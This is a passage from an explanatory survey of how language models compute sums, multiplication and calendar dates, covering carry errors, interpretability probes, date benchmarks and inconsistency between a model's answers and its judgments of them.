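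In an example with longer numbers, the model calculated 651507672825+369229089834+294552136401 as 1315289000060 instead of 1315288899060. The first wrong digit is in the millions column, where the model wrote 9, as if the carry were 1, instead of 8. The last six digits of the three numbers add up to 899,060, so the potential there was about 0.90 and the carry should have been 0.

The estimated noise increased with the number of addends, to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five. Putting these values into the formula gives the following chances of error:

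| Carry potential | Three addends | Four addends | Five addends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 34% | 43% | 47% |
| 0.90 | 2% | 20% | 34% |
| 1.50 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 5% |

With five addends, the carry can be wrong even when the potential is halfway between two whole numbers. Wen and colleagues found similar error patterns in Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B, with $R^2$ of about 0.7 and estimated noise of 0.05 and 0.07.

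The formula is better at predicting where errors occur than how many there are. If the decimal part of the potential is spread evenly between 0 and 1, noise of 0.05 makes only about 4% of digits wrong, which means about a third of eleven-digit answers contain an error. In a related experiment with sums of the same size, Qwen3-4B got 72% of its answers wrong. So some of its errors must have another source, or the noise must vary more than a single value of $\sigma$ allows.

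#### Comparison with one-column lookahead

The two accounts agree on which two-number sums are hard. When the next column adds up to 9, the potential is between 0.90 and 1.08, near the threshold. It is 0.98 for 256+142 and 1.02 for 147+255.

The two explanations make different predictions for sums such as 250+140, where the potential is 0.90. A model that could see only the tens column would have to guess on this sum, just as it would on 256+142. If the noise is 0.05, noisy rounding predicts an error rate of about 2% for 250+140 and 34% for 256+142.

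The results from Mistral and Gemma fit noisy rounding somewhat better. If their noise were also 0.05, the formula would predict that when the tens add up to 9, accuracy is about 68% with a carry from the units and 76% without one. The observed figures were 77–81% and 71–86%, and guessing would give 50%. This is only a rough check, because the noise estimate comes from a different model and a different task. Grouping Mistral's and Gemma's errors by potential would be a better test and would require no new experiments on the models' internals.

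### Pushing the model across a threshold

Wen and colleagues also looked at how Qwen3-4B's last-layer activity varies with the carry. For a fixed column sum, the activity moves gradually from one digit's region to the next digit's as the potential rises. Errors lie mostly in the gaps between regions.

To test whether this direction affects the output, they took sums where the column total ended in 3, so that a carry of 1 gives the digit 4 and a carry of 2 gives 5. They calculated the average activity for correct answers of each kind and pushed individual examples along the line between the two averages. The table shows the push needed to change the digit, in the study's units:

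| Potential | Correct digit | Digit written | Push needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.62 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 toward 5 |
| 1.96 | 4 | 5 | 0.1 toward 4 |
| 2.00 | 5 | 4 | 0.3 toward 5 |
| 2.36 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 toward 4 |

The two wrong digits changed more easily than the two correct ones, as the account predicts. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the researchers intervened in the last layer, just before the network turns its activity into scores for each token. Moving the activity from the average for 4 toward the average for 5 would raise the score of 5 whether or not the model had estimated a carry potential. The pushes also show that the wrong answers were close calls, but accounts other than noisy rounding could explain that too. An intervention in an earlier layer, where the model is still working out the carry, would be more convincing.

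### Reading the right digit from a wrong answer

If the model is often only slightly wrong, its activity may still contain information about the correct digit. Wen and colleagues trained probes on the last layer of Qwen3-4B to read several quantities as it wrote the fifth digit of the answer:

| Quantity | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Digit the model is about to write | 98.81% |
| Last digit of the column sum, without the carry | 98.60% |
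| Incoming carry | 96.84% |
| True digit | 94.85% |
| Carry potential, rounded down | 92.08% |
| Whether the model's digit is correct | 82.41% |

The 94.85% for the true digit includes the many digits the model gets right, where the true digit and the written digit are the same, so it doesn't show that a probe could correct nearly all of the model's mistakes. Wen and colleagues tested correction more directly by letting a similar probe overrule the model. The probe corrected about 32% of the wrong digits and made about 2% of the right ones wrong.

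Their own correction method uses two probes, one to read the last digit of the column sum and one to estimate the carry potential. The method replaces the model's digit if it does not match the column sum plus any plausible carry. A tolerance of 0.1 around the estimated potential prevents the method from changing the model's digit in close cases. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.26% to 89.56%, and the share of fully correct sums from 28.1% to 32.4%. With no tolerance, the method corrected more of the wrong digits (44%) but made so many correct digits wrong that only 23.2% of sums were fully correct.

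When the researchers supplied the true carry and used a probe only for the column sum, 96.0% of digits were correct, compared with 90.5% when they supplied the true column sum and used a probe for the carry. The model's activity therefore represents the column sum more reliably than the carry.

#### Detecting errors before they appear

Sun and colleagues tested whether probes could detect an error from Gemma 2 2B's activity at the equals sign, before the model wrote its answer. Because the model makes few mistakes, they assembled a set of 800 three-digit sums that included both right and wrong answers from the model. In the later layers, probes for the hundreds digit could identify both the digit the model was about to write and the true digit with over 90% accuracy. Most of their error detectors, which predicted whether the two digits would differ, were also over 90% accurate, and some came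 close to 95%.

The detectors also worked on sums within written reasoning. Sun and colleagues gave the model word problems that require only addition and had it write each step as an equation. Detectors trained only on isolated sums were about 85% accurate on these steps. When the model wrote its reasoning in free form, the best detector was 72% accurate.

They then used a detector to decide when to interrupt the model. It flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. After each flagged step, they added a message saying that the step looked suspicious and had the model redo the equation. This corrected 21 of the 178 errors (11.8%) and left all 22 correct steps unchanged. A message saying that the step was definitely wrong corrected only 9% and changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

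#### Is the probe doing the sum?

A probe that reads the true digit may be doing some of the arithmetic itself. The model's activations at the equals sign contain information about both numbers, and a probe trained on correct answers could learn to add them. Its success would then show only that the model had encoded the two numbers.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the probes were simply adding the original digits. At layer 5 of 26, probes could read the digits of the two numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. If probes could add, they should also have found the true answer at that layer, but they only did so accurately in much later layers, which is good evidence that they don't simply add the digits.

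But the activity in later layers may include column sums and a rough estimate of the carry, which a probe could combine to do the last step of the addition itself. Sun and colleagues therefore conclude that the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the answer, which the model fails to decode fully. This is a weaker claim than their headline result might suggest, which is that the probes find a clean copy of the correct answer.

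The error detectors could be using another shortcut. Suppose Gemma 2 2B, like Gemma-7B, makes nearly all its mistakes when the tens digits add up to 9. A detector that flagged every such sum would catch nearly all the errors and wrongly flag about a tenth of the correct answers. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, it would be about 95% accurate, as good as the best detectors in the study, without any information about the correct answer. It would also work on sums within written steps. Testing the detectors only on sums whose tens digits add up to 9 would show whether they can do more than recognize a hard problem.

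#### Did the model "know" the answer?

Both studies support the claim that, for some errors, the model's activity contained information that an outside classifier, trained on thousands of correct answers, could use to do better than the model did. In that sense, it is reasonable to say that the model knew the right digit but failed to say it.

About two thirds of Qwen3-4B's wrong digits stayed wrong when the probe for the true digit overruled the model, so we can't conclude that the model had finished the sum correctly and then miswritten it. Noisy rounding doesn't imply that the right answer was available either. If the true potential is 0.98 and the model's estimate is 1.01, nothing in that estimate shows that it is too high. A probe can correct the digit only if the network has other information about the carry, or if the noise enters after the network has made a good estimate. Wen and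 colleagues favor the second explanation, that models often have a correct potential and fail when they turn it into a digit. But they also found that the carry was the least reliable part of what the probes could read, which counts against this explanation, at least as a general rule.

The model also seems unable to use the information when prompted to. Wen and colleagues adapted Sun and colleagues' method and told Qwen3-4B to redo digits that a probe had flagged. This corrected fewer than one in a thousand wrong digits and lowered overall accuracy. In Gemma 3 4B, it corrected 18% of the wrong digits but made enough correct ones wrong to cancel out the gain.

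All of these are small open models, with between 2 and 8 billion weights. The results may not carry over to large commercial models.

### Longer numbers

The largest models also make mistakes when the numbers are long enough. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested several models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on sums of two numbers of 1 to 100 digits. As the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except a version of Gemini that could run code. Most of the models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits, even though a response counted as correct if any number in it was the right answer.

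To see how much of a model's ability comes from a single forward pass, researchers have to limit its written reasoning. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compares models at their lowest and highest reasoning settings. An answer counted as correct only if its first 15 significant digits were right:

| Model | Addition, lowest | Addition, highest | Multiplication, lowest | Multiplication, highest |
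|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 98.4% | 14.2% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2% | 91.0% | 20.6% | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 74.6% | 92.4% | 20.2% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 64.4% | 92.0% | 18.2% | 64.2% |

The lowest setting turned reasoning off for DeepSeek and Qwen but only reduced it to a minimum for GPT-5 and Gemini, so the figures for GPT-5 and Gemini may slightly overstate what they can do without writing any steps. The gap between results with and without much reasoning is much larger for multiplication than for addition. GPT-5 was nearly perfect at multiplying with reasoning, but no better than the other models without much of it.

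*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (July 2026) reports that, without written reasoning, most models solve over 90% of multiplication problems with three-digit numbers, but even frontier models fail with five-digit numbers. Its main multiplication test therefore uses four-digit numbers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that all the models fail at 15-digit multiplication, but that frontier models stay above 50% accuracy up to eight digits, which suggests that they were writing out steps.

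### Why multiplication is harder

Adding two $n$-digit numbers takes $n$ column sums, but multiplying them requires $n^2$ products of single digits, as well as carries. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, studied what this means for training. They trained a network with only two layers to multiply four-digit numbers, without any general training on text. Number the digits of both factors from the right, starting at 0, and call them $a_i$ and $b_j$. Digit $c_k$ of the product is then

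$$c_k = \Big(\sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}\Big) \bmod 10,$$

where $r_{k-1}$ is the carry from the previous column. Since that carry depends on all the columns before it, each digit depends on every product with $i+j \le k$.

Standard training, on problems and answers alone, produced less than 1% accuracy. A network with 12 layers did no better. The digits that the small network learned show where the difficulty is:

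| Digit of the answer | Products that affect it | Learned? |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 1 | Yes, early |
| Tens | 3 | Yes, early |
| Hundreds | 6 | Yes, later |
| Thousands to millions | 10 to 16 | No |
| Ten millions | 16 | Yes, early |

All 16 products affect the leading digit, but a rough estimate of the answer's size is usually enough to find it. Finding the middle digits requires nearly all the products, and an estimate doesn't help. Writing the leading digit first can't explain the failure either, because Bai and colleagues had the network read and write numbers starting with the units.

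The same two-layer network reached 100% accuracy when its training examples initially included written steps, which the researchers gradually removed until only the problem and answer remained. In the resulting network, each first-layer attention head attends to a pair of digits and stores information about their product at an earlier position. Second-layer heads then collect the products needed for the current digit. Standard training never produced this arrangement, but training also succeeded when the researchers added a second goal, predicting the running total for each column. A network can therefore be large enough to multiply in a single pass per digit and still not learn to do so from answers alone.

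*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues instead that the difficulty comes from writing numbers in a line. If the products are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, as in long multiplication on paper, each step uses only nearby values, and a network with 321 weights is enough to multiply. This is a good argument that multiplication isn't inherently difficult for neural networks, but the grid is less helpful to a language model, which receives its input as a line of tokens.

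A model that writes out the partial products can still get a multiplication wrong if it then has to add them all at once. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer network that was nearly perfect at adding two numbers but got every multi-digit multiplication wrong. For 983 × 43, it correctly split the problem into smaller products, such as 900 × 40 = 36,000, but gave the answer as 43,992 instead of 42,269. In the final step it had to add six numbers at once, and other problems required adding as many as nine. Because multiplication involves so much addition, *Close enough?* (2026) suggests that multiplication errors may also cluster where the carry potential is close to a whole number.

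## How models compute with dates

Date arithmetic also involves carrying, but at irregular points. Days carry into months after 28, 29, 30 or 31, and months carry into years after 12. February has 29 days in years divisible by 4, except century years not divisible by 400, such as 2100.

### Counting the days between two dates

To count the days from 25 February to 10 March 2024, a model first has to work out that February has 29 days that year. There are four days from 25 to 29 February and another ten to 10 March, so the answer is 14.

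In a leap year, 14 days pass between 25 February and 10 March. That count includes only one of the two end dates, so a festival that opens on 25 February and closes on 10 March lasts 15 days. When asked how many days pass, a model that counts both end dates will answer 15, and one that forgets the leap day will answer 13. A model that makes both mistakes will still answer 14, because the errors cancel out.

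One question can't identify the mistake, but a few intervals can:

| Interval | Correct | Counts both end dates | Forgets the leap day | Gives every month 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February to 10 March 2024 | 14 | 15 | 13 | 15 |
| 25 February to 10 March 2023 | 13 | 14 | 13 | 15 |
| 25 March to 10 April 2024 | 16 | 17 | 16 | 15 |

The same dates in 2100 test the century exception. The correct answer from 25 February to 10 March is 13 days, but a model that treats every fourth year as a leap year will answer 14.

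### Finding the weekday of a date

Weekdays repeat every seven days, so only the remainder after division by 7 matters. Let $m_i$ be the length of month $i$, and let $w_0$ be the weekday of 1 January, with the weekdays numbered from 0 to 6. Day $d$ of month $k$ comes $n$ days after 1 January and falls on weekday $w$:

$$n = m_1 + \dots + m_{k-1} + d - 1, \qquad w = (w_0 + n) \bmod 7.$$

For 15 August 2027, January to July have 212 days, so $n = 212 + 15 - 1 = 226$. Dividing 226 by 7 gives 32 weeks and a remainder of 2. The year begins on a Friday, so 15 August is a Sunday.

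A model could recall some parts of this, compute others within a forward pass, and write out the rest:

| Part | Plausible route | Possible slip | Answer after the slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 is a Friday | Recall | Uses 2026, which began on a Thursday | Saturday |
| February has 28 days | Recall, plus the leap-year rule | Treats 2027 as a leap year | Monday |
| January to July have 212 days | Recalled total or written additions | Is off by 10 | Wednesday or Thursday |
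| 15 August is 226 days after 1 January | One forward pass | Forgets to subtract 1 | Monday |
| 226 leaves a remainder of 2 | Written division | Gets a remainder of 3 | Monday |
| Two days after Friday is Sunday | One forward pass | Counts Friday as the first day | Saturday |

Almost any mistake can make the weekday wrong by one day, so it is hard to infer the cause from a one-day error. A three-day error is more informative. Ten days are a week and three days, so the error could come from a sum that is off by ten, with the right last digit but the wrong tens digit.

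Small models made many mistakes when adding even four or five numbers at once, and this sum has seven month lengths. A model that answers immediately therefore probably takes a shortcut. For example, it may have memorized that 15 August 2026 is a Saturday. A common year is 52 weeks and one day long, so the same date in 2027 is one weekday later. The shift is two weekdays if a 29 February lies in between.

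A shortcut works for distant dates because the Gregorian calendar repeats every 400 years. Those 400 years contain 97 leap days and last 146,097 days, which is exactly 20,871 weeks. So 27 October 1606 was a Friday, like 27 October 2006.

### Dates in pieces

Tokenizers often split or merge the year, month and day in a date written in digits, so a model has to recognize these parts before it can calculate with the date. Bhatia and colleagues introduced a "date fragmentation ratio" to measure how badly a tokenizer breaks up the parts, and built a set of 6,500 test questions about past, present and future dates. Their probes and analysis of attention suggest that models put the pieces back together as the date passes through the layers, and that larger models need fewer layers to do this. Models usually combine the pieces in a different order from the year, month, day order that people would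 use.

*What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the relationship between fragmentation and accuracy on date arithmetic varies by language. In Hausa, accuracy fell very consistently as fragmentation increased (a correlation of −0.97). The correlation was only −0.17 in English and was also weak in German and Chinese. The study suggests that the same fragments appear so often in widely used languages that models learn to join them.

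The Hausa result could reflect a lack of training examples rather than tokenization, because a date format that is rare in the training text also tends to be split into more pieces. For English, the weak correlation is fairly good evidence that tokenization is not the main problem. Tokenization can't be the problem in questions such as "What is two days after Friday?", which contain no digits.

### Weekdays and months on a circle

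Researchers have also looked most closely inside the network at how models handle questions in words. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that models arrange weekdays and months in circles. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that split a model's activity into many features, and grouped features that point in similar directions. In GPT-2, one group held the seven weekdays in order around a circle, and other groups did the same for the months and the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B had circles for weekdays and months.

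The weekday and month circles are like those of the number helix, except that a full turn takes 7 days or 12 months. Neighboring days are about 51° apart, with Sunday next to Monday, and neighboring months are 30° apart. The weekday circle can also represent times between two days. In Mistral, "very late on Monday" is closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" is.

A circle would be convenient for calendar questions because moving past Sunday leads back to Monday without any division by 7. Engels and colleagues tested models on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", using every starting point and every distance up to one full cycle. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the 49 weekday questions and 143 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10, about as many as guessing would, so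 a good representation is not enough to produce correct answers.

To test whether Llama and Mistral use the circle, the researchers edited the models' internal activity at the weekday's position in the prompt. They moved the point on the circle to where a different weekday belongs and set the rest of the activity at that position in the prompt to its average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer toward the new weekday's answer almost as strongly as copying in the whole layer's activity from a prompt about that weekday. They also tried points that match no weekday, at various distances from the circle's center, and found that Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

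These interventions are good evidence that the models read the starting day from the circle. They don't show that the models find the answer by rotating along it, because the researchers changed only the input to the calculation.

### August plus six is 14

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that when Llama 3.1 8B is asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, the same way it adds any two numbers, and then converts 14 to February. The calculation doesn't seem to involve rotating around a circle of months.

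They searched for small parts of the residual stream that they could swap between prompts with a predictable effect. For example, if they take the starting month from "six months after October" and insert it into "two months after April", the model should answer December. At the last position in the prompt, these swaps worked more than 95% of the time just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after that MLP, the success rate for swapping the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and swaps of the answer began to work. The pattern was similar for months, weekdays, hours and plain addition, so this MLP seems to combine the two inputs in all four tasks.

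The researchers then swapped activity between tasks. When they inserted the result of 6+8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Such swaps produced the expected answer about as often as the model answers ordinary month questions correctly, and at least 40% of the time for weekdays and hours. In the other direction, they inserted the result of "six months after August" into a plain addition problem. The model answered 14, or sometimes 114, and never named a month. Counting answers that were 100 too high, it gave the predicted sum in more than 60% of such cases. It also distinguished 3 from 15, although both stand for March.

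Probes trained only on plain addition gave similar results. They found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the calendar tasks, not 7 or 12, and changing those waves changed the month or weekday the model named. But this required making the waves ten times stronger than normal, so other parts of the network probably influence the answer too.

Only 28 neurons in layer 18's MLP, about 0.2% of the total, do most of its adding. Removing them cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the others in that MLP left it at 86%. Two of the 28 track whether the sum is odd or even. Switching off these two in the month task moved probability from the right month to its neighbors, so a weak signal in a couple of neurons could make an answer wrong by one month.

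#### Where the calculation goes wrong

For distances up to one full cycle, the model answered 82% of month questions, 92% of weekday questions and 97% of hour questions correctly. Most errors were on questions whose answer falls past the end of the cycle, such as two months after December.

When the model gets a month question wrong, it often seems to have added correctly and then failed to convert the sum to a month. For "twenty months after October", it should compute 10+20=30 and then convert 30 to June. On month questions that the model got wrong, inserting its internal result into an addition problem produced the correct sum 63% of the time. This resembles the carry errors in which a probe could read the right digit but the model wrote another. The evidence is stronger here because the model's own later layers read out the number, so an outside probe could not have done the adding.

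How the model gets from 14 to February is unknown because Feucht and colleagues did not study this step. In their weekday task the sum is never more than 21, so a small table of stored results would be enough: 1, 8 and 15 are all Monday. Such a table wouldn't help with 15 August 2027, which is 226 days after Friday 1 January. With Monday as 1, the sum is 5+226=231, and the model would have to divide by 7 and take the remainder. Llama 3.1 8B did badly on explicit problems of this kind, and Engels and colleagues found the same for Llama 3 8B and Mistral. Friday plus 226 days is therefore probably too hard for this mechanism, though nobody seems to have tested it.

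#### Circle or sum?

The two studies can be reconciled. Feucht and colleagues also found the circle at the position of the starting weekday or month. At the last position, where the model combines the two inputs, they found no circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after layer 18. So the model may store a month on a circle, convert it to a number for the addition, and then put the result back on a circle. However, Feucht and colleagues looked for circles only among the five directions in which the activity varied most, so they could have missed a fainter one.

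These models behave less consistently than the mechanism suggests. Llama 3 8B did much better on months than on weekdays, while Llama 3.1 8B did better on weekdays. In *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026), a Llama model got 86% of weekday questions right, while Llama 3 8B had scored 59% on questions with almost the same wording. Differences in model version, prompts and scoring could explain these results. If so, a single score is a poor measure of how well Llama models do weekday arithmetic.

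Researchers have much less evidence about dates than about addition. The detailed account covers one model and one kind of question, adding a short interval to a month, a weekday or an hour. It doesn't cover counting backward or finding the interval between two dates. There seems to be no published circuit study of how a model applies month lengths or the leap-year rule, or of how it finds the weekday of a full date. The main evidence on those tasks comes from benchmarks, which show only the models' answers.

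### Errors of exactly one day

Fatemi, Kazemi and colleagues (2024), in *Test of Time*, wrote 1,850 questions about calculating with dates and times. They started from questions that people had proposed, removed those that required memorizing the calendar, and generated new versions with different values. The models they tested are now several generations old:

| Type of question | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
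|---|---|---|---|
| Convert between time zones | 74% | 88% | 90% |
| Add to or subtract from a date or time | 59% | 76% | 71% |
| Find the time between two dates or times | 15% | 16% | 14% |

In one question of the last type, Stella was born on 16 December 1999 and William on 3 October 2000, and the model has to give Stella's age in days when William is 400 days old. William was born 292 days after Stella, so she is 692 days old. Those 292 days include 29 February 2000. A model that applies the rule that century years are not leap years, but not the exception for years divisible by 400, will answer 691.

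An error of exactly one day was the most common mistake on these questions, but only about 21% of GPT-4's wrong answers and 25% of Gemini's were within a day of the right one. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that models often get close and then make a mistake in the final steps. That may be true of those cases, but a leap-year mistake at the start of the calculation would also produce an error of one day.

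Some of the other mistakes involved the order of the dates. There are eight months from 11 February to 11 October 2002, but a model sometimes answered four, the number of months from October to the following February.

*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) includes newer results for *Test of Time*. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 66.9% and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano scored 32.0%. These scores combine all question types, and the scoring program marks an answer wrong if it can't parse the format, so the results don't show how much models have improved at counting days.

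### Answers without much working

#### Japanese eras

Japan's traditional calendar counts years within eras, and the count restarts when a new emperor takes the throne. Heisei 31 ended on 30 April 2019, and Reiwa 1 began the next day. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues tested eleven models on this calendar in *Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?* (2025). Their prompts contained solved examples without intermediate steps, so the models had to answer directly.

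GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and the models built for Japanese were nearly perfect at converting a Western year to a Japanese one. They did worse at finding the date ten years later when a new era had begun in between. Ten years after 19 September, Heisei 27, is 19 September, Reiwa 7, but some models answered with the year Heisei 37, which never existed. Writing 29 February 2017 for the day after 28 February is the same kind of mistake. In both cases, the model adds correctly but doesn't restart the count when the era or month ends.

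The best results depended heavily on the era. The Japanese model llm-jp-3-13b answered 99% of these questions correctly when the date moved from Heisei to Reiwa, but 82% when it moved from Showa to Heisei. All the English and Japanese models did badly on the two older transitions, both before 1930, although the procedure is the same. The training text for llm-jp-3-13b is public, and the model's accuracy correlated with how often years of the later era appear in that text (r = 0.996). This result is at most suggestive because it covers only four transitions and one model.

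Sasaki and colleagues also asked for the birth years of Japanese people in both calendars. All the models did better with Western years. When a model built for Japanese gave the right Japanese year, it also gave the right Western year more than 80% of the time in some cases, but only about half the time in others. These models rarely make mistakes when converting between the calendars, so if they had worked out one year from the other, the two should almost always have agreed. At least some of them seem to store the same birth year twice, or to store it in one calendar without being able to use it in the other.

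#### Clock changes and time zones

The title of *When 1+1 ≠ 2* refers to the night when clocks go forward and one minute after 1:59 is 3:00. The paper introduces a benchmark, CivilTime-Bench, which also covers the hour that occurs twice in autumn, time zones such as Nepal's (5 hours and 45 minutes ahead of UTC), the international date line, working days, and numbered weeks. A date can fall in a numbered week of the previous year, as 1 January 2021 does in week 53 of 2020.

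A program generated 10,000 of the test questions. A language model wrote another 500, phrased as more natural requests, and three people checked them. Answers had to match the correct answer exactly, and replies could be at most 128 tokens long, which left little room for intermediate steps. GPT-5-nano may still have reasoned a little before answering, as GPT-5 does even at its lowest reasoning setting.

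| Model | Generated questions | Natural questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 76.9% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 57.3% | 57.8% |
| Phi-4 | 40.8% | 28.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 19.0% | 17.0% |

The two commercial models answered only 1,000 of the generated questions. With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-5-nano's score on the natural questions rose to 76.6%, the best result on that set.

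Some errors are failures to answer in the required format rather than calendar errors. Llama 3.1 8B scored zero because it repeated the prompt instead of answering, and reached about 29% on the natural questions once the instructions described the required format. With the same instructions, Phi-4 produced a valid format for 97.8% of the generated questions, up from 74.6%, but its accuracy fell from 40.8% to 35.8%.

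Further training on 60,000 generated examples raised Llama's score on the generated questions to 86.6%, but its score on the natural ones was only 39.6%. Mistral scored 81.4% and 45.2%. Both models probably learned much more about the templates than about the rules of the calendar. Differences in format could explain some of the gap, since the answer to a natural question about week numbers is a date, while the answer to a generated one is a week label.

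### Written reasoning and tools

In *SPAN*, Miao, Fu and Wei (2025) let models write out their reasoning. For each question, the model must move a date by a few days, weeks or years and convert the result to another calendar. The conversion is always between the Gregorian calendar (the usual Western one) and the Chinese, Hebrew, Islamic, Persian or Indian Shaka calendar. The 37,380 questions use starting dates from 1960 to 2060.

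Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 34.5% correct, typically writing 150 to 300 tokens per answer. OpenAI's o1, which writes much longer chains of thought, reached 59.3%. Web search barely helped GPT-4o, but it reached 95.3% when it instead wrote a program that could call a calendar converter.

Half of the benchmark's question types ask whether a given date is correct, and the right answer is always yes, so a model that always said yes would get them all right. Accuracy was on average 19 points higher on these questions than on those that ask for a date. The 95.3% mostly measures whether GPT-4o can call the converter properly, because the benchmark uses the same converter to produce the correct answers.

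The models were much less accurate for future dates than for past ones, even with written reasoning. A model that applied a calendar's rules should do about equally well on both, at least where those rules are purely arithmetic. Text about past years contains many pairs of equivalent dates, so the models may have recalled a nearby pair and counted from there. The models were also 4 to 17 points better at converting from the Gregorian calendar than to it. Miao and colleagues suspect that the training text contains more conversions from the Gregorian calendar, which would also suggest recall.

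The highest scores reported in these studies are:

| Task | Working or tools | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Weekday after a short interval | None | 92% (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Ten years later, Heisei to Reiwa | None | 99% (llm-jp-3-13b) |
| Clock changes and time zones, natural questions | Very little working | 76.6% (GPT-5-nano) |
| Days or hours between two dates or times | No comparison with and without working | 16% (GPT-4) |
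| Conversion between calendars | Long written reasoning | 59.3% (o1) |
| Conversion between calendars | Code and a converter | 95.3% (GPT-4o) |

Only the last two rows can be compared with each other, because the other tasks differ too much. Benchmarks that show the calendar as a picture would be even harder to compare, because they also test whether the model can read the image. All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones now exist, so the low scores in particular are probably out of date.

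## What it means for internal pathways not to share information

Some of the models that Sasaki and colleagues tested gave a person's birth year correctly in the Western calendar but not in the Japanese one, although they rarely made mistakes when converting between the two. This could be described by saying that the pathways that produce the two answers don't share information. But people use that description for at least three different claims, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

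Two pathways share information, in a fairly exact sense, if intervening to change what one carries also changes what the other produces.

| Claim | Example | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel pathways contribute to one answer | The rough size and the last digit of 36+59 | Disabling one pathway leaves the other's contribution intact |
| Different questions about one fact use different pathways | Naming the color of bananas, and judging whether "Bananas are yellow" is true | Changing the color in one pathway affects only one of the answers |
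| One pathway produces an answer and another produces talk about it | Multiplying two numbers, and explaining how to multiply | Disabling the explanation leaves the multiplication intact, and the reverse |

A model can contradict itself when parallel pathways lead to different replies, or to different sentences in one reply, because the network has no step that guarantees they agree. This doesn't happen when the pathways are combined before the model writes anything. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, works out the size and the last digit of 36+59 largely separately and then combines them, so a fault in either pathway leads to a wrong number rather than a contradiction.

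### Yellow bananas

According to The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, a summary of a January 2026 MIT Technology Review article, Anthropic found that Claude uses one mechanism for the fact that bananas are yellow and another to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. The two mechanisms are not connected.

Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, compared a model that contradicts itself to a book that praises pizza on page 5 and pasta on page 17. It makes little sense to ask which food the book really prefers. He also suggested that a user might start talking to Claude and end up talking to "something else".

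The public evidence for this finding seems to be press accounts, with no technical write-up. The Decoder doesn't mention which version of Claude the researchers studied, what they measured, or whether they intervened on the model's internals. In a convincing experiment, researchers would change the color in the first mechanism so that Claude answered "red" when asked what color bananas are, and then ask it whether "Bananas are yellow" is true. If Claude still said yes, the two mechanisms would be separate in the sense defined above.

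The two mechanisms have to differ somewhat. The model has to get from "bananas" to "yellow" to name the color, whereas it receives both words and has to choose between yes and no when it judges the statement. The surprising part of the claim is that the mechanisms don't share a record of the fact.

The book analogy fits separate conversations best, because within one conversation a model can use attention to read its earlier answer, whereas page 17 of a book can't change based on what is on page 5.

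### Producing an answer and checking it

In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, Li and colleagues (2023) compared the answers a model generates with its judgments of those answers. For example, a model that answers 13 when asked for 8+5 should also accept "8+5=13" as true. Even the best models of the time often contradicted themselves. Further training for consistency made models more consistent on six tasks and improved their answers, their judgments or both, without labeled data. This suggests that the architecture doesn't force answers and judgments to disagree.

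*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard. The researchers scored a set of candidate answers by how readily the model generates each one and by how readily it accepts each one, and expected the two sets of scores to correlate. Suppose a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia and accepts Canberra when asked, but would accept Sydney just as readily. It would pass the simpler test and fail this one. The researchers found large gaps between the two sets of scores in question answering, tasks about word meanings, and next-word prediction. Their training method narrowed the gap by 31.8% on average.

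More capable models don't necessarily have a smaller gap between how well they judge answers and how well they answer. *UQ* (2025) compared OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3 on very hard questions. From the weakest model to the strongest, accuracy at judging another model's answers rose faster than accuracy at answering the questions.

A model can be better at checking answers than at producing them without having separate pathways for the two, just as people often recognize a name they couldn't recall. *The Future of Facts* (2026) tests this asymmetry by teaching models invented facts. The models were reliably better at verifying the facts than at producing them, but only within a certain range of exposure. An earlier study had found no gap for Qwen-2 on a standard set of factual questions, which *The Future of Facts* attributes to how well the training text covers such facts.

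A single stored fact could produce this pattern. To answer "Canberra", the model has to give that word a higher score than every alternative, but to accept it, the model only has to prefer "yes" to "no". A weakly stored fact might be enough for the model to accept the answer but not to produce it. If a model gives a correct answer and then rejects it, separate pathways are a more plausible explanation than a single weakly stored fact.

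### Facts that work in one direction

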